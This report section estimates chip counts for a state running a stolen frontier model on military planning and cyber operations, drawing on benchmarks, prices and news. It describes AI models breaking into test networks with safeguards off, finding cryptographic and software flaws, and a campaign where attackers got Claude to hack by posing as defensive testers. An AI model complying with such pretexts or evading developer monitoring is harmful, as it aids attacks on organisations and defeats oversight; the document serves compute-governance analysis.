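A second benchmark shows the same weakness. AA-AgentPerf, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures how many coding agents a system can serve at a fixed speed. At 20 tokens per second per agent, *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* (2026) lists 2,594 agents per megawatt for the H200 and 61,354 for the GB300. An H200 draws at most 700 watts, so each chip serves fewer than two agents, or roughly 40 output tokens per second. A GB300 draws up to 1,400 watts and could serve as many as 86 agents, or about 1,700 tokens per second.

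Some of that gap is due to software. Nvidia submitted the settings for the GB300, but Artificial Analysis had to work out the H200's settings itself and expects they could be improved (*First results from AA-AgentPerf*, 2026). An H100 has about 40 percent of a GB300's arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. If engineers tuned Hopper chips equally well and had enough memory for the caches, Erdil's formula suggests that an H100 should do about 40 percent of a GB300's work. A state with only Hopper chips would have a strong reason to attempt that tuning.

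### Huawei chips

There is much less evidence on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek has run part of its official V4 service on them since the model's release, according to Shan and colleagues, so they work at scale. The current generation comes in two versions. The cheaper Ascend 950PR is for prefill, and the 950DT has faster memory and suits decode.

Huawei reports the time per decode step, which isn't directly comparable with tokens per second. Many serving systems use speculative decoding, in which a small, fast component predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. One step can therefore produce several tokens, and it produces more when the text is predictable. To convert Huawei's figure to tokens per second, users need to know how many predicted tokens the model accepts per step in their own work.

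A newsletter's account of *DeepSeek-V4* gives a throughput of 4,700 tokens per second for one Ascend 950 running V4 Pro, with 8,000 tokens of input and 20 milliseconds per token. That is enough for 94 simultaneous tasks at 50 tokens per second each. The figure is second-hand and almost certainly covers decode alone, with other chips processing the input.

Huawei rates the 950DT at about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, half the H100's rate. V4 Pro needs about 98 billion operations per token, so if the chip achieves 40 percent of its rated speed during prefill, it reads about 4,100 tokens per second. If it had to read eight new input tokens for every output token, it would write about 460 tokens per second. That would be surprisingly good next to the H200's 160 or so, but the 950DT figure is a calculation that favors the manufacturer, while the H200 figure was measured independently.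 No independent test of the 950DT against Nvidia's chips on the same workload seems to be public yet. Huawei's older Ascend 910 chips would probably do worse.

### Larger models

A stolen closed model is likely to be larger than V4 Pro. The obvious way to scale the figures is by active parameters, since both the arithmetic per token and the amount of expert weights read depend on them. A model with 5 trillion parameters and the same active share as V4 Pro would have about 150 billion active parameters, three times as many as V4 Pro, so each chip would process about a third as many tokens.

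This rule is very rough, as MLPerf's results show. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b has about 5 billion active parameters, a seventh of R1's 37 billion, so a GB300 should run it seven times as fast as R1, but it runs it only 1.8 times as fast. Llama 2 70B uses all 70 billion parameters for each token, so it should run about half as fast as R1, but it runs 1.7 times as fast. The models are tested on different questions with answers of different lengths, and they also differ in how they store their caches and how many chips they need.

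Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, is a more relevant test because Quilici and colleagues use it as a stand-in for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5, which they believe are of similar size. In vLLM's tests, a GB300 processed one-seventh as many tokens per second with K3 as with V4 Pro, although K3 is less than twice as large. At 100 tokens per second per task on a B300, the difference was only a factor of two, based on a figure for K3 in Morph's *InferenceX, explained*. K3 was only a few weeks old when vLLM published its tests, and engineers had had less time to work on it than on V4 Pro. A thief with an unfamiliar model would be in a similar or worse position.

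### Throughput values and the fleet formula

For a workload large enough that memory is no longer the constraint, the fleet formula reduces to $N = D / (86{,}400 \times r \times u)$, the daily demand divided by what one accelerator delivers in a day. Suppose 10,000 agents each write 50 tokens per second. Together they write 500,000 tokens per second, or 43.2 billion per day. If each chip writes 1,000 tokens per second and does useful work 60 percent of the time, then

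$$N = \frac{43.2 \times 10^9}{86{,}400 \times 1{,}000 \times 0.6} \approx 830$$

The 60 percent utilisation is a guess that allows for broken chips, maintenance and quiet periods. A state with a long queue of non-urgent work could achieve a higher rate. The agents would write less than this, since they spend part of their time waiting for programs to run or web pages to load.

Mixing different kinds of tokens can easily lead to a wrong estimate. For example, dividing the same demand, which counts only output tokens, by the 83,000 tokens per second from AgentX would lead to the false conclusion that 10 chips are enough for 10,000 agents.

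A throughput of 1,000 output tokens per second is near the top of what a Blackwell chip has achieved with V4 Pro in agent work, so it is too optimistic for most stolen models. The table gives a range of throughputs per chip, assuming the agents also read long inputs, mostly from the cache. The central values are for a model with about 5 trillion parameters.

| Chip | H100-equivalents per chip | Low | Central | High | Chips for the 10,000 agents, central value |
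|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 class | 1 | 10 | 50 | 400 | about 17,000 |
| Blackwell class | 2.5 | 50 | 200 | 1,000 | about 4,200 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | 5 | 40 | 300 | about 21,000 |

For Blackwell, the high value assumes a model the size of V4 Pro and excellent software. The low value is the bottom of K3's estimated range. Dividing the GB300's results on V4 Pro by three gives 150 to 360, and K3's results suggest 50 to 140. The compromise of 200 is closer to the results for V4 Pro, the better-tuned model.

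The central value for the H100 is about a third of the H200's output on V4 Pro with short inputs. The high value is 40 percent of Blackwell's, consistent with the difference in hardware, and the low value is about a third of the H200's output in AA-AgentPerf, rounded down. There is little evidence for Huawei's chips beyond their specifications. The 950DT has half the H100's arithmetic speed and slightly more memory bandwidth, so its central value is a little below the H100's. Its high value is about a third below the estimate of 460 because that estimate relies on a second-hand figure.

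The central values differ by a factor of five between chips, but they are much closer per H100-equivalent, at 50 for the H100 and 80 for the Blackwell and Huawei chips. The 10,000 agents would need about 17,000 H100-equivalents if the chips were Hopper, or about 10,000 if they were Blackwell or Huawei. For a treaty that counts H100-equivalents, the choice of chip therefore matters less than the uncertainty about throughput, which is a factor of 20 for Blackwell and 40 or more for the others.

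### From a bill to a number of chips

Prices offer a way to check such estimates without knowing the throughput. A company that sells access to a model normally charges at least what its chips cost to run. If a workload would cost $S$ dollars at public prices, and one hour of one chip costs $c$ dollars, the company cannot be using more than

$$H = \frac{S}{c}$$

chip-hours to serve it. Dividing the chip-hours for one day by 24 gives the largest number of chips that could be running around the clock.

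Erdil assumed a rental rate of $2 an hour for an H100 in 2025, which now looks slightly high. SemiAnalysis lists rental rates between $1.73 and $2.60 for the newer B200, and its cost figures for the H200 imply that a large operator who owns the chips pays about $1.22 an hour. A bill of $1 million a day covers at most 21,000 H100s at $2 an hour, or 34,000 at $1.22. The lower rate gives a safer ceiling because it allows for more chips. For the GB300, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* gives an ownership cost of $2.31 an hour, which puts the limit at 18,000 chips.

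The ceiling can be far too high. vLLM's hour of agent work would have cost $2,926 at Opus 5 prices, enough to pay for almost 1,270 GB300s for that hour, but 12 GB300s running V4 Pro did the work. With K3, the ceiling was 233 chips and 16 were used. Opus 5 may well be a larger model that needs more chips, but its price also has to cover Anthropic's research, training costs, staff and profit.

The same conversion in reverse turns a published cost per token into a throughput. Shan and colleagues put the cost of V4 Pro on a GB300 at $0.156 per million output tokens, for requests with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, but that price probably covers input and output tokens together. At $2.31 an hour, the chip would then generate about 460 output tokens per second. If the price covered output alone, the chip would generate 4,100 per second while also processing eight times as many input tokens. That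 would take more than 70 percent of its peak 8-bit arithmetic and make it more than ten times as fast as a B200 on the same workload.

A ceiling based on prices fails if the seller loses money, as a company might to attract customers. Flat-rate subscription prices are especially unreliable because heavy users can cost more than they pay. The ceiling also applies only to the seller's own fleet, not to a thief with older chips and less efficient software.

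## How large a fleet would military planning need?

The fleet formula still needs a figure for demand. For military planning, almost all the public evidence comes from the United States, whose armed forces use two large AI platforms. GenAI.mil gives staff access to commercial chatbots, mainly for office work. The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources on one map and helps staff choose and strike targets.

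### What the Pentagon uses

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025. By September 2026, 1.7 million of the Pentagon's 3 million personnel had used it, about 500,000 of them nearly every day, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026). A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher count. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have published how many tokens these people use.

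The Army's experience with another platform, Ask Sage, gives a rough idea of use per person. *AI tokens are a consumable. The Pentagon should manage them like one* (Suhy, 2026) reports that users received at least 200,000 tokens a month, or about 7,000 a day. The Army promised unlimited tokens in May and had run out by mid-June. *US Army forced to reinstate limits on AI token usage* (TechRadar, 2026) puts the annual pack at 100 million tokens, which Suhy treats as the whole Army's supply. But 100 million tokens can't be the whole Army's supply if the monthly allotment is right, because they would last only about 40 people a year. The allotment is plausible for someone who asks a chatbot a few questions a day.

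Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* has a better figure for Maven, whose use reached about 20 billion tokens in one day during the 38-day American air war against Iran in 2026. The Pentagon's spokesperson said daily use hit that level "at one point", though Suhy and TechRadar both repeat it as the average for the whole war. Peak daily use had risen by 4,425 percent, so the earlier peak was about 440 million tokens.

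Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Users therefore averaged between 200,000 and 400,000 tokens each on the peak day, compared with about 24 million for the average Meta employee. Most Maven users were probably asking questions and reading the answers, and few could have been running agents all day.

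Maven's user base is still growing. The Marine Corps expanded its licences on October 1 (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). But usage figures may become harder to find. Since the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office, experts have urged it to publish more about its work, as it used to (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

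Language models do only part of Maven's work. Separate computer-vision models find vehicles and buildings in video and satellite images. Language models search intelligence reports, summarise them, answer questions and draft possible plans. Anthropic's Claude has filled that role, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*.

### Courses of action

A course of action is a candidate plan that sets out which forces would do what, and when. The US Air Force's DASH experiments have tested how well software can produce such plans. In each of the two experiments described below, six companies and one Air Force team built tools, and military staff tried them.

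The second experiment, in July 2025, involved matching aircraft and weapons to targets. The software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the human team took 16 minutes to produce three, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Some of the software's options would have failed, for example because they relied on an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. The Pentagon judged the software about as accurate as the humans. It also said that in one case, a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

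The third experiment, in September 2025, set harder problems that combined air, sea, space, cyber and electronic warfare. People took about 19 minutes to produce their plans, and 48 percent of those plans were viable and tactically valid, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The tools took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans met the same standard. The Air Force did not publish the other tools' scores or the number of plans it graded.

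The comparison also put the humans at a disadvantage. Most of them had trained for air operations, and the organisers deliberately gave them unfamiliar problems under time pressure, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, but the company with the best tool had first cleaned up the spreadsheets and rewritten the text in a form its software could use. The colonel in charge said none of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

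Later experiments combined tools from several companies. In May 2026, a captain said his team could complete five or six taskings in the time it had previously needed for one (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that a Space Force officer was in charge of a joint crew in the most recent experiment. Neither account gives an error rate.

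None of this would take many chips. The heaviest use was in the second experiment, where two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If a language model had written each solution in 1,000 tokens, each company would have needed about 1,700 output tokens per second. At the central rate of 200 tokens per second per chip, that takes about eight Blackwell chips, fewer than the nine needed just to hold the weights of a model with 5 trillion parameters. The software may not have used a language model for this, since ordinary search algorithms can match weapons to targets.

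### Wargaming, logistics and images

Wargaming could use many more tokens, because models can play against each other without anyone watching. Suppose a game has ten roles and 30 turns, and on each turn every role reads 50,000 tokens and writes 2,000. One game would take about 16 million tokens. A thousand games a day would take 16 billion, close to Maven's peak, and 100,000 games a day would need about 7,000 Blackwell chips on the assumptions below. Running a hundred times as many games would give less than a hundred times as much insight, because if the model misjudges how the adversary would react, it will probably make the same mistake in most of them.

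The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said at the conference Harper covered that the military is good at tactical uses of AI but has yet to connect its supply data well enough to prepare for a war of 90 or 180 days. A language model could read maintenance records, contracts and parts requests, while conventional software would still do most of the route and stock calculations.

Images could add much more. Running the stolen model on 1,000 video feeds, at one frame per second and 1,000 tokens per frame, would take 86 billion tokens a day. Small computer-vision models do this work with much less compute, so the estimates below leave it out.

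### From users to chips

The Pentagon's token figures probably include input. At 25 input tokens for each output token, a Blackwell chip that writes 200 tokens per second handles about 5,000 in total, and an H100 about 1,300. Staff work in shifts and their requests come in bursts, so a utilisation of 50 percent is more realistic here than 60. If 50,000 users each needed 2 million tokens a day, the total would be 100 billion, and the fleet would be

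$$N = \frac{100 \times 10^9}{86{,}400 \times 5{,}000 \times 0.5} \approx 460$$

Two million tokens is five to ten times what the average Maven user needed on the peak day. It allows each person a moderate amount of agent work.

The smallest case in the table is a planning cell of 20 people. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with a targeting cell of about that size. According to an assessment cited by CSIS, it matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. For a theatre headquarters, which runs a war in one region, the table uses the figure for Maven's peak day. This is a high estimate, because the figure covers Maven users everywhere. The whole-force cases start from GenAI.mil's 500,000 near-daily users. The lowest of these cases assumes 250,000 tokens per user per day, which Breaking Defense describes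 as the upper end for a civilian power user.

| Case | Tokens per day, input and output | Blackwell chips | In H100-equivalents | H100s, if used instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning cell, 20 users at 2 million | 40 million | 9 | 23 | 32 |
| Theatre headquarters, Maven's peak day | 20 billion | 93 | 230 | 360 |
| 50,000 users at 2 million | 100 billion | 460 | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| Whole force, 500,000 users at 250,000 | 125 billion | 580 | 1,400 | 2,200 |
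| Whole force, 500,000 users at 2 million | 1 trillion | 4,600 | 12,000 | 18,000 |
| Whole force at Meta's rate | 12 trillion | 56,000 | 140,000 | 210,000 |

The planning cell would use only a fifth of one Blackwell chip's daily output, so it would need the minimum of nine chips, plus a few for the cache.

The theatre headquarters would need 370 Blackwell chips at the low throughput value and 19 at the high one. The central estimate rises from 93 to about 260 if there are eight input tokens per output token, as there were for the lone analyst, although shorter inputs would also let each chip generate output faster.

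The estimate of 93 chips can be checked against API prices. At Claude Opus 5 prices, Maven's peak day would have cost about $32,000 if 96 percent of the input came from the cache, or $115,000 if none did. At $2.31 an hour for a GB300, those amounts would pay for at most 580 and 2,100 chips, respectively, running all day. The estimate is well below both.

### Demand in a crisis

Maven's peak during the war was about 45 times its previous peak. A single copy of the model on nine Blackwell chips could have handled several times the earlier peak but only about a tenth of the wartime one. To meet the wartime peak, a state would need to have about 80 more chips ready beforehand or take them from other work.

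A whole force has more slack because much of its demand is routine. Suhy, chief technology officer at a contractor, recommends capping routine drafting and setting aside a reserve for emergencies. But when the Army ran short in June, it limited everyone equally. Suppose a force that normally uses 125 billion tokens a day halved that use during a crisis and added 20 billion for the war. Its total would fall to about 83 billion, so it would need no extra chips. If it instead let everyone's use triple, it would need about 1,700 Blackwell chips, or 4,300 H100-equivalents.

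### What a stolen model would add

A state can download open models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro or Kimi K3 instead of stealing a closed one, and the best open models are only some months behind the closed ones. That gap probably matters little for summarising reports and drafting orders. No public experiment seems to have compared a frontier model with an open one on the same military planning task.

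The available evidence suggests that other things matter more than the size of the fleet. In DASH, careful data preparation and a single correction to an algorithm seem to have made a large difference. The exercises in which 20 people matched 2,000 took place before Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, so the result can't be due to Claude.

However, CSIS reports that an anonymous official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. This is one person's estimate of the benefit of having any language model, and an open model might provide the same benefit. A better model could still help a lot with long plans, where one mistake can spoil every later step.

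Chinese military researchers evidently think American models are useful. Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patent applications. They found that several institutions with military links had distilled American models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026). These documents show what researchers have tried, but they are weak evidence of what military units use every day. For specific tasks, a small distilled model may be a cheaper alternative to theft.

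The risk of discovery grows with the number of users. Twenty planners might keep a secret, but 500,000 daily users would probably notice if the model wrote like Claude or called itself Claude. Military planning alone therefore looks like a weak reason to steal a frontier model. But a state that had already stolen one for another purpose could give it to a planning cell at very little extra cost.

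### Chips, data and trust

Pentagon officials complain about a shortage of computing power even though, by this estimate, about a hundred chips could have handled Maven's busiest day. Part of the explanation is that the estimate leaves out computer vision and training. Security requirements also increase the number of chips needed. James Mazol, a senior research official, told the conference that the Pentagon needs secure government-owned data centres, as well as chips in containers close to the fighting. Each separate network needs at least one full copy of the model. A state with three levels of classification in six regions would need 18 copies, or at least 162 Blackwell chips, even if hardly anyone used them.

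The tokens themselves cost little. Even at the higher of the two bills above, a year of peak days would cost about $42 million. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, according to CSIS.

Much of the difficulty is in connecting the data. Maven drew on 179 data sources in one regional command in 2024. Before such systems existed, analysts spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it, according to Maven's founder, Drew Cukor. By September 2026, Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, the Pentagon's AI chief said in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Changing the model is also slow. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in 2026, a senior official said he couldn't easily turn on other models because integrating them into classified systems takes a lot of work. *Responsibly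 Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fight* describes a similar problem with a tool called Donovan. Army units found faults in it, but nobody fixed them because the units' funding covered only licences. A state that stole a model would have to do this integration without the developer's help.

Trust seems to be less of an obstacle in the office than in combat. In 2025, fewer than 50,000 Pentagon staff used AI in their jobs, according to The War Zone, and a year later 1.7 million had used GenAI.mil. The Space Force general who described the second DASH experiment expects that people will have to check AI-written combat plans for the foreseeable future. An officer who spends five minutes on each plan can check about 100 in a shift. A thousand officers could therefore check about 100,000 a day, and a dozen Blackwell chips could write that many at 1,000 tokens per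 plan.

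## How large a fleet would cyber operations need?

Public evidence on AI hacking is mostly in dollars, because testers and developers report what the work cost at the seller's prices. As before, dividing a bill by the hourly cost of a chip gives a ceiling on the chip-hours used. The ceilings below are based on an H100 rental price of $2 to $3 an hour. At the $1.22 an hour that a large owner pays for an H200, they would be about 60 percent higher than at $2.

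### A complete break-in

The best evidence on a whole operation comes from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Three OpenAI models tried to break into Zero Energy, the simulated network of a fictional research company. AISI spent five months building and securing the network, which, unlike AISI's earlier simulations, contained no weak route for models to find.

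GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the test network on all 12 attempts, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so on all 11 that it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, although more time or different instructions might have helped, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). Both models cost $10 to $11 an hour to run, so the newer one was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner.

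At $2 to $3 an hour, $168 buys 56 to 84 H100-hours. Spread over 15.4 hours, that is about four or five H100s running at once. A state making 1,000 such attempts a day would have about 640 in progress at any time and would need at most 2,300 to 3,500 H100s.

AISI's test conditions favored the attacker. The network had automated security controls but no security team to monitor it or respond. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, similar to what an attacker with a foothold but no passwords would have. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users. The test therefore can't show whether the models could stay hidden or do damage on a live network. Thesis9 reports that AISI nevertheless regards the result as a lower bound on what the models can do.

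AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the public versions. They are more relevant to a thief, who could run the stolen weights without the developer's account checks and monitoring.

### Cryptographic research

A state might also want to break the codes that protect other states' data. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports two attempts to find such weaknesses with Claude Mythos Preview, each costing about $100,000 at API prices.

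One result concerned HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers couldn't forge. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Working with a researcher who didn't specialize in the field, the model found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, the expected work of recovering a key fell from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$ operations. Larger keys are still impractical to attack, and nobody had deployed HAWK, so the result put no real data at risk. *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026), a cryptography blog post, argues that the attack is concerning because it extends well-known tools without fundamentally new mathematics, and AI is well suited to such work.

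The HAWK project took about 60 hours. If that was elapsed time, the work used at most 560 to 830 H100s. Anthropic also says the researcher and the model worked on the attack over the course of a week. If the spending was spread evenly over that week, the maximum falls to between 200 and 300 H100s.

The other project concerned AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The model made the best known attack on a weakened version 200 to 800 times faster, but the attack remains completely impractical and doesn't work on the full cipher. The model wrote a billion output tokens during the project, which is a useful figure for estimating the size of a fleet.

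### How far prices overstate the chips

When the token count is known, the fleet formula can estimate the chip-hours needed without using the price. At the central rates of 50 output tokens per second for an H100 and 200 for a Blackwell chip, and 60 percent utilisation, a billion tokens take about 9,300 H100-hours or 2,300 Blackwell-hours. The upper limit inferred from the price of the same work is 33,000 to 50,000 H100-hours, about four or five times as many. At $2.31 per Blackwell-hour, the computing would cost about $5,300, a nineteenth of the bill.

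The rest of the price covers Anthropic's other costs and its profit, and can also reflect demand for the model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Mythos Preview at $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Claude Opus 5. At that rate, a billion output tokens would cost $125,000 before any charge for input, so the $100,000 figure must be heavily rounded or based on a lower price.

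If the HAWK project also used about a billion tokens, it would have needed about 150 H100s or 39 Blackwell chips for 60 hours.

If each attempt at Zero Energy were a single agent writing 50 tokens per second for the full 15.4 hours, it would write about 2.8 million tokens. A thousand attempts a day would need about 270 Blackwell chips or 1,100 H100s, well under the ceiling. The number of chips needed would be lower if the agent spent much of its time waiting for programs to run, and higher if it started several helpers.

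### Searching for flaws

Many break-ins exploit software flaws, which a state could search for in advance. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video library, cost about $10,000.

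The run that found the most serious OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50. Carlini and colleagues warn that this number makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. A better estimate of the cost of finding the flaw is the $20,000 spent on all the runs, 400 times as much, minus the value of the other findings.

After finding a flaw, an attacker must still build a working attack that exploits it. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview produced attacks on recently patched Windows flaws for about $2,000 each, which buys at most 1,000 H100-hours. Such attacks still work against anyone who has not installed the patch.

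The largest public search is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave companies and software maintainers access to Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own products. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Its May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that in roughly the first month, Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed that 91 percent were real and 62 percent were high or critical.

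At Anthropic's prices, a state that spent $20,000 on each of 1,000 projects would spend $20 million. The AES project cost about $100 per million output tokens, so $20 million would buy about 200 billion tokens. Generating them in 30 days would take about 640 Blackwell chips or 2,600 H100s. This estimate is probably too high, because most projects are smaller than OpenBSD.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that 21 large organisations reported 262 percent more serious flaws in May than their 2025 average, but it could not separate the effect of a better model from that of a larger search. If the larger search explains most of the rise, a state could get similar results by running an open model on the same chips, and would have less reason to steal a closed one. Spending more on a search won't always turn up more flaws, however. On curl, a heavily audited program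 that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

### Failures and defenders

If an attempt takes $h$ chip-hours and succeeds with probability $p$, the average cost of a success is

$$\frac{h}{p}$$

In Zero Energy, all 12 attempts succeeded, so $p$ was close to 1. The true rate could be as low as 78 percent, at 95 percent confidence, but that would raise the average number of attempts per success by less than a third. On Cooling Tower, an earlier AISI simulation, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, an average of 3.3 attempts per success.

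The formula assumes that one failure doesn't affect the next attempt. That is true in a simulation, because AISI can reset the network. A real security team that notices an intruder will close the way in and look for others. It may also warn other organisations, which makes the same flaw less useful elsewhere. More chips don't solve this, and a thousand clumsy attempts a day might draw attention to the fleet behind them.

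The models seem to be weaker at staying hidden than at breaking in. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security testing company Irregular, found that the model scored 100 percent on simulated network attacks but 52 percent on evasion, barely above the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 percent. An operation that had to pass three independent tests of that difficulty would succeed about one time in seven. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets. That seems to conflict with AISI's result, but the two groups used different targets, and AISI's models began with a foothold.

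A tenfold allowance for failed attempts therefore seems reasonable for well-defended targets, but it could easily be too small for the best-defended ones, which are often the ones a state most wants to reach.

### A campaign that used a commercial model

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a hacking campaign that used its commercial model Claude. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, the group got Claude to cooperate by presenting the work as defensive testing, and Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation. The group targeted about 30 companies and government agencies and broke into some of them. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage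 Campaign* (2025) reports that Anthropic then banned the accounts.

With a stolen copy, the group would have needed no deception and faced no ban. It also would have needed few chips. One copy of a 5-trillion-parameter model running on nine Blackwell chips could make about 30 attempts a day like those on Zero Energy, if the cache is compact enough to fit beside the weights. At that rate, the group could have tried every target once within a day.

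### Three scales

| Work | Blackwell chips | In H100-equivalents | H100s, if used instead | Ceiling from prices, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operation, or up to 30 attempts a day | 9 | 23 | 32 | 70 to 105 |
| Campaign, 1,000 attempts a day | 270 | 670 | 1,100 | 2,300 to 3,500 |
| Same campaign with ten times the attempts | 2,700 | 6,700 | 11,000 | 23,000 to 35,000 |
| One project like HAWK, in 60 hours | 39 | 96 | 150 | 560 to 830 |
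| Search of 1,000 software projects in 30 days | 640 | 1,600 | 2,600 | 9,300 to 14,000 |
| All of Glasswing's $100 million, in 90 days | 1,100 | 2,700 | 4,300 | 15,000 to 23,000 |

The ceiling in the first row is for 30 attempts a day. The ceiling for a single attempt is four or five H100s, too few to hold the model. OpenAI can charge for so small a share because many customers use the same copy, but a thief would need enough hardware to run a whole copy.

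The table covers breaking in and finding flaws, but a state also has to read what it steals. Ten gigabytes of text is about 2.5 billion tokens. If a Blackwell chip processes 5,000 tokens per second, again at 60 percent utilisation, reading that much takes about 230 chip-hours, compared with about 6.5 for the break-in itself. A state that stole this amount 100 times a day would need almost 1,000 Blackwell chips to read it, more than three times as many as it would need for 1,000 break-in attempts a day. It would probably use keyword searches or a small open model to sort the material first.

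### Effect per chip

Cyber operations probably have a larger effect per chip than military planning. The 460 Blackwell chips estimated earlier would give 50,000 military staff a moderate amount of help, much of which an open model could provide. Fewer chips would be enough to attempt break-ins at 1,000 networks a day, and about 40 were enough to find a weakness in HAWK that human reviewers had missed. Most attempts to break a serious cryptographic scheme would probably find nothing useful, but one success against a widely used scheme could be worth more than the whole fleet.

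A few months' lead in model quality can also matter more here than the number of chips. GPT-5.6 Sol never got into Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra, released within months of it, got in every time. A state with only the older model might not have got in even with more chips. The two models scored 94 and 100 percent on the easier tasks in Irregular's network test, so the newer model's advantage shows mainly on hard targets.

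Attackers already have the tools they need to break into weak targets. In November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It blamed freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses. A stolen frontier model would be most useful to a state trying to get into networks that these tools can't breach.

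### Limits other than chips

Anthropic notes that, besides developing an attack, attackers need time and resources to find targets, deliver the attack and avoid detection. Models can do some of this, but people did 10 to 20 percent of the work in the 2025 campaign. Suppose a typical operation would take a person 100 hours and people still do a tenth of it. A thousand operations a day would then need 1,250 staff on eight-hour shifts, several times the number of Blackwell chips.

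Checking the results can also take longer than producing them. The model worked on AES for about a week, but two Anthropic researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check because they could run it and see it work. Most software flaws can be tested the same way, and an attacker needs only a few that work, so it has less checking to do than a defender, who has to confirm, report and repair every serious flaw.

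Defenders have an advantage because they can use the same models openly on their own code. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's chief executive as saying that the Linux project alone fixed more than 1,000 flaws in October. Each fix can make a flaw in a state's private collection worthless, so the state would have to keep searching for new ones. Fixes take time, though, and by late May maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported.

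Attacks have so far grown more slowly than the ability to carry them out. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, software makers were issuing patches at record rates but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. This may be partly because criminals and states need time to adopt new tools, and the rise that the NCSC reported in November could be the start of a larger one. But a state also has to decide which networks are worth the diplomatic risk of getting caught. The NCSC expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). An intelligence service with 50 high-priority targets would benefit little from being able to attack 1,000 a day.

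## How large a fleet would automated AI research need?

Automated AI research needs chips both to run the models that act as researchers and to run their experiments, most of which involve training or testing other models. A state that steals a model can use it to do the research, but it still has to supply the hardware for the experiments. Military planning and hacking require hardly any such experiments.

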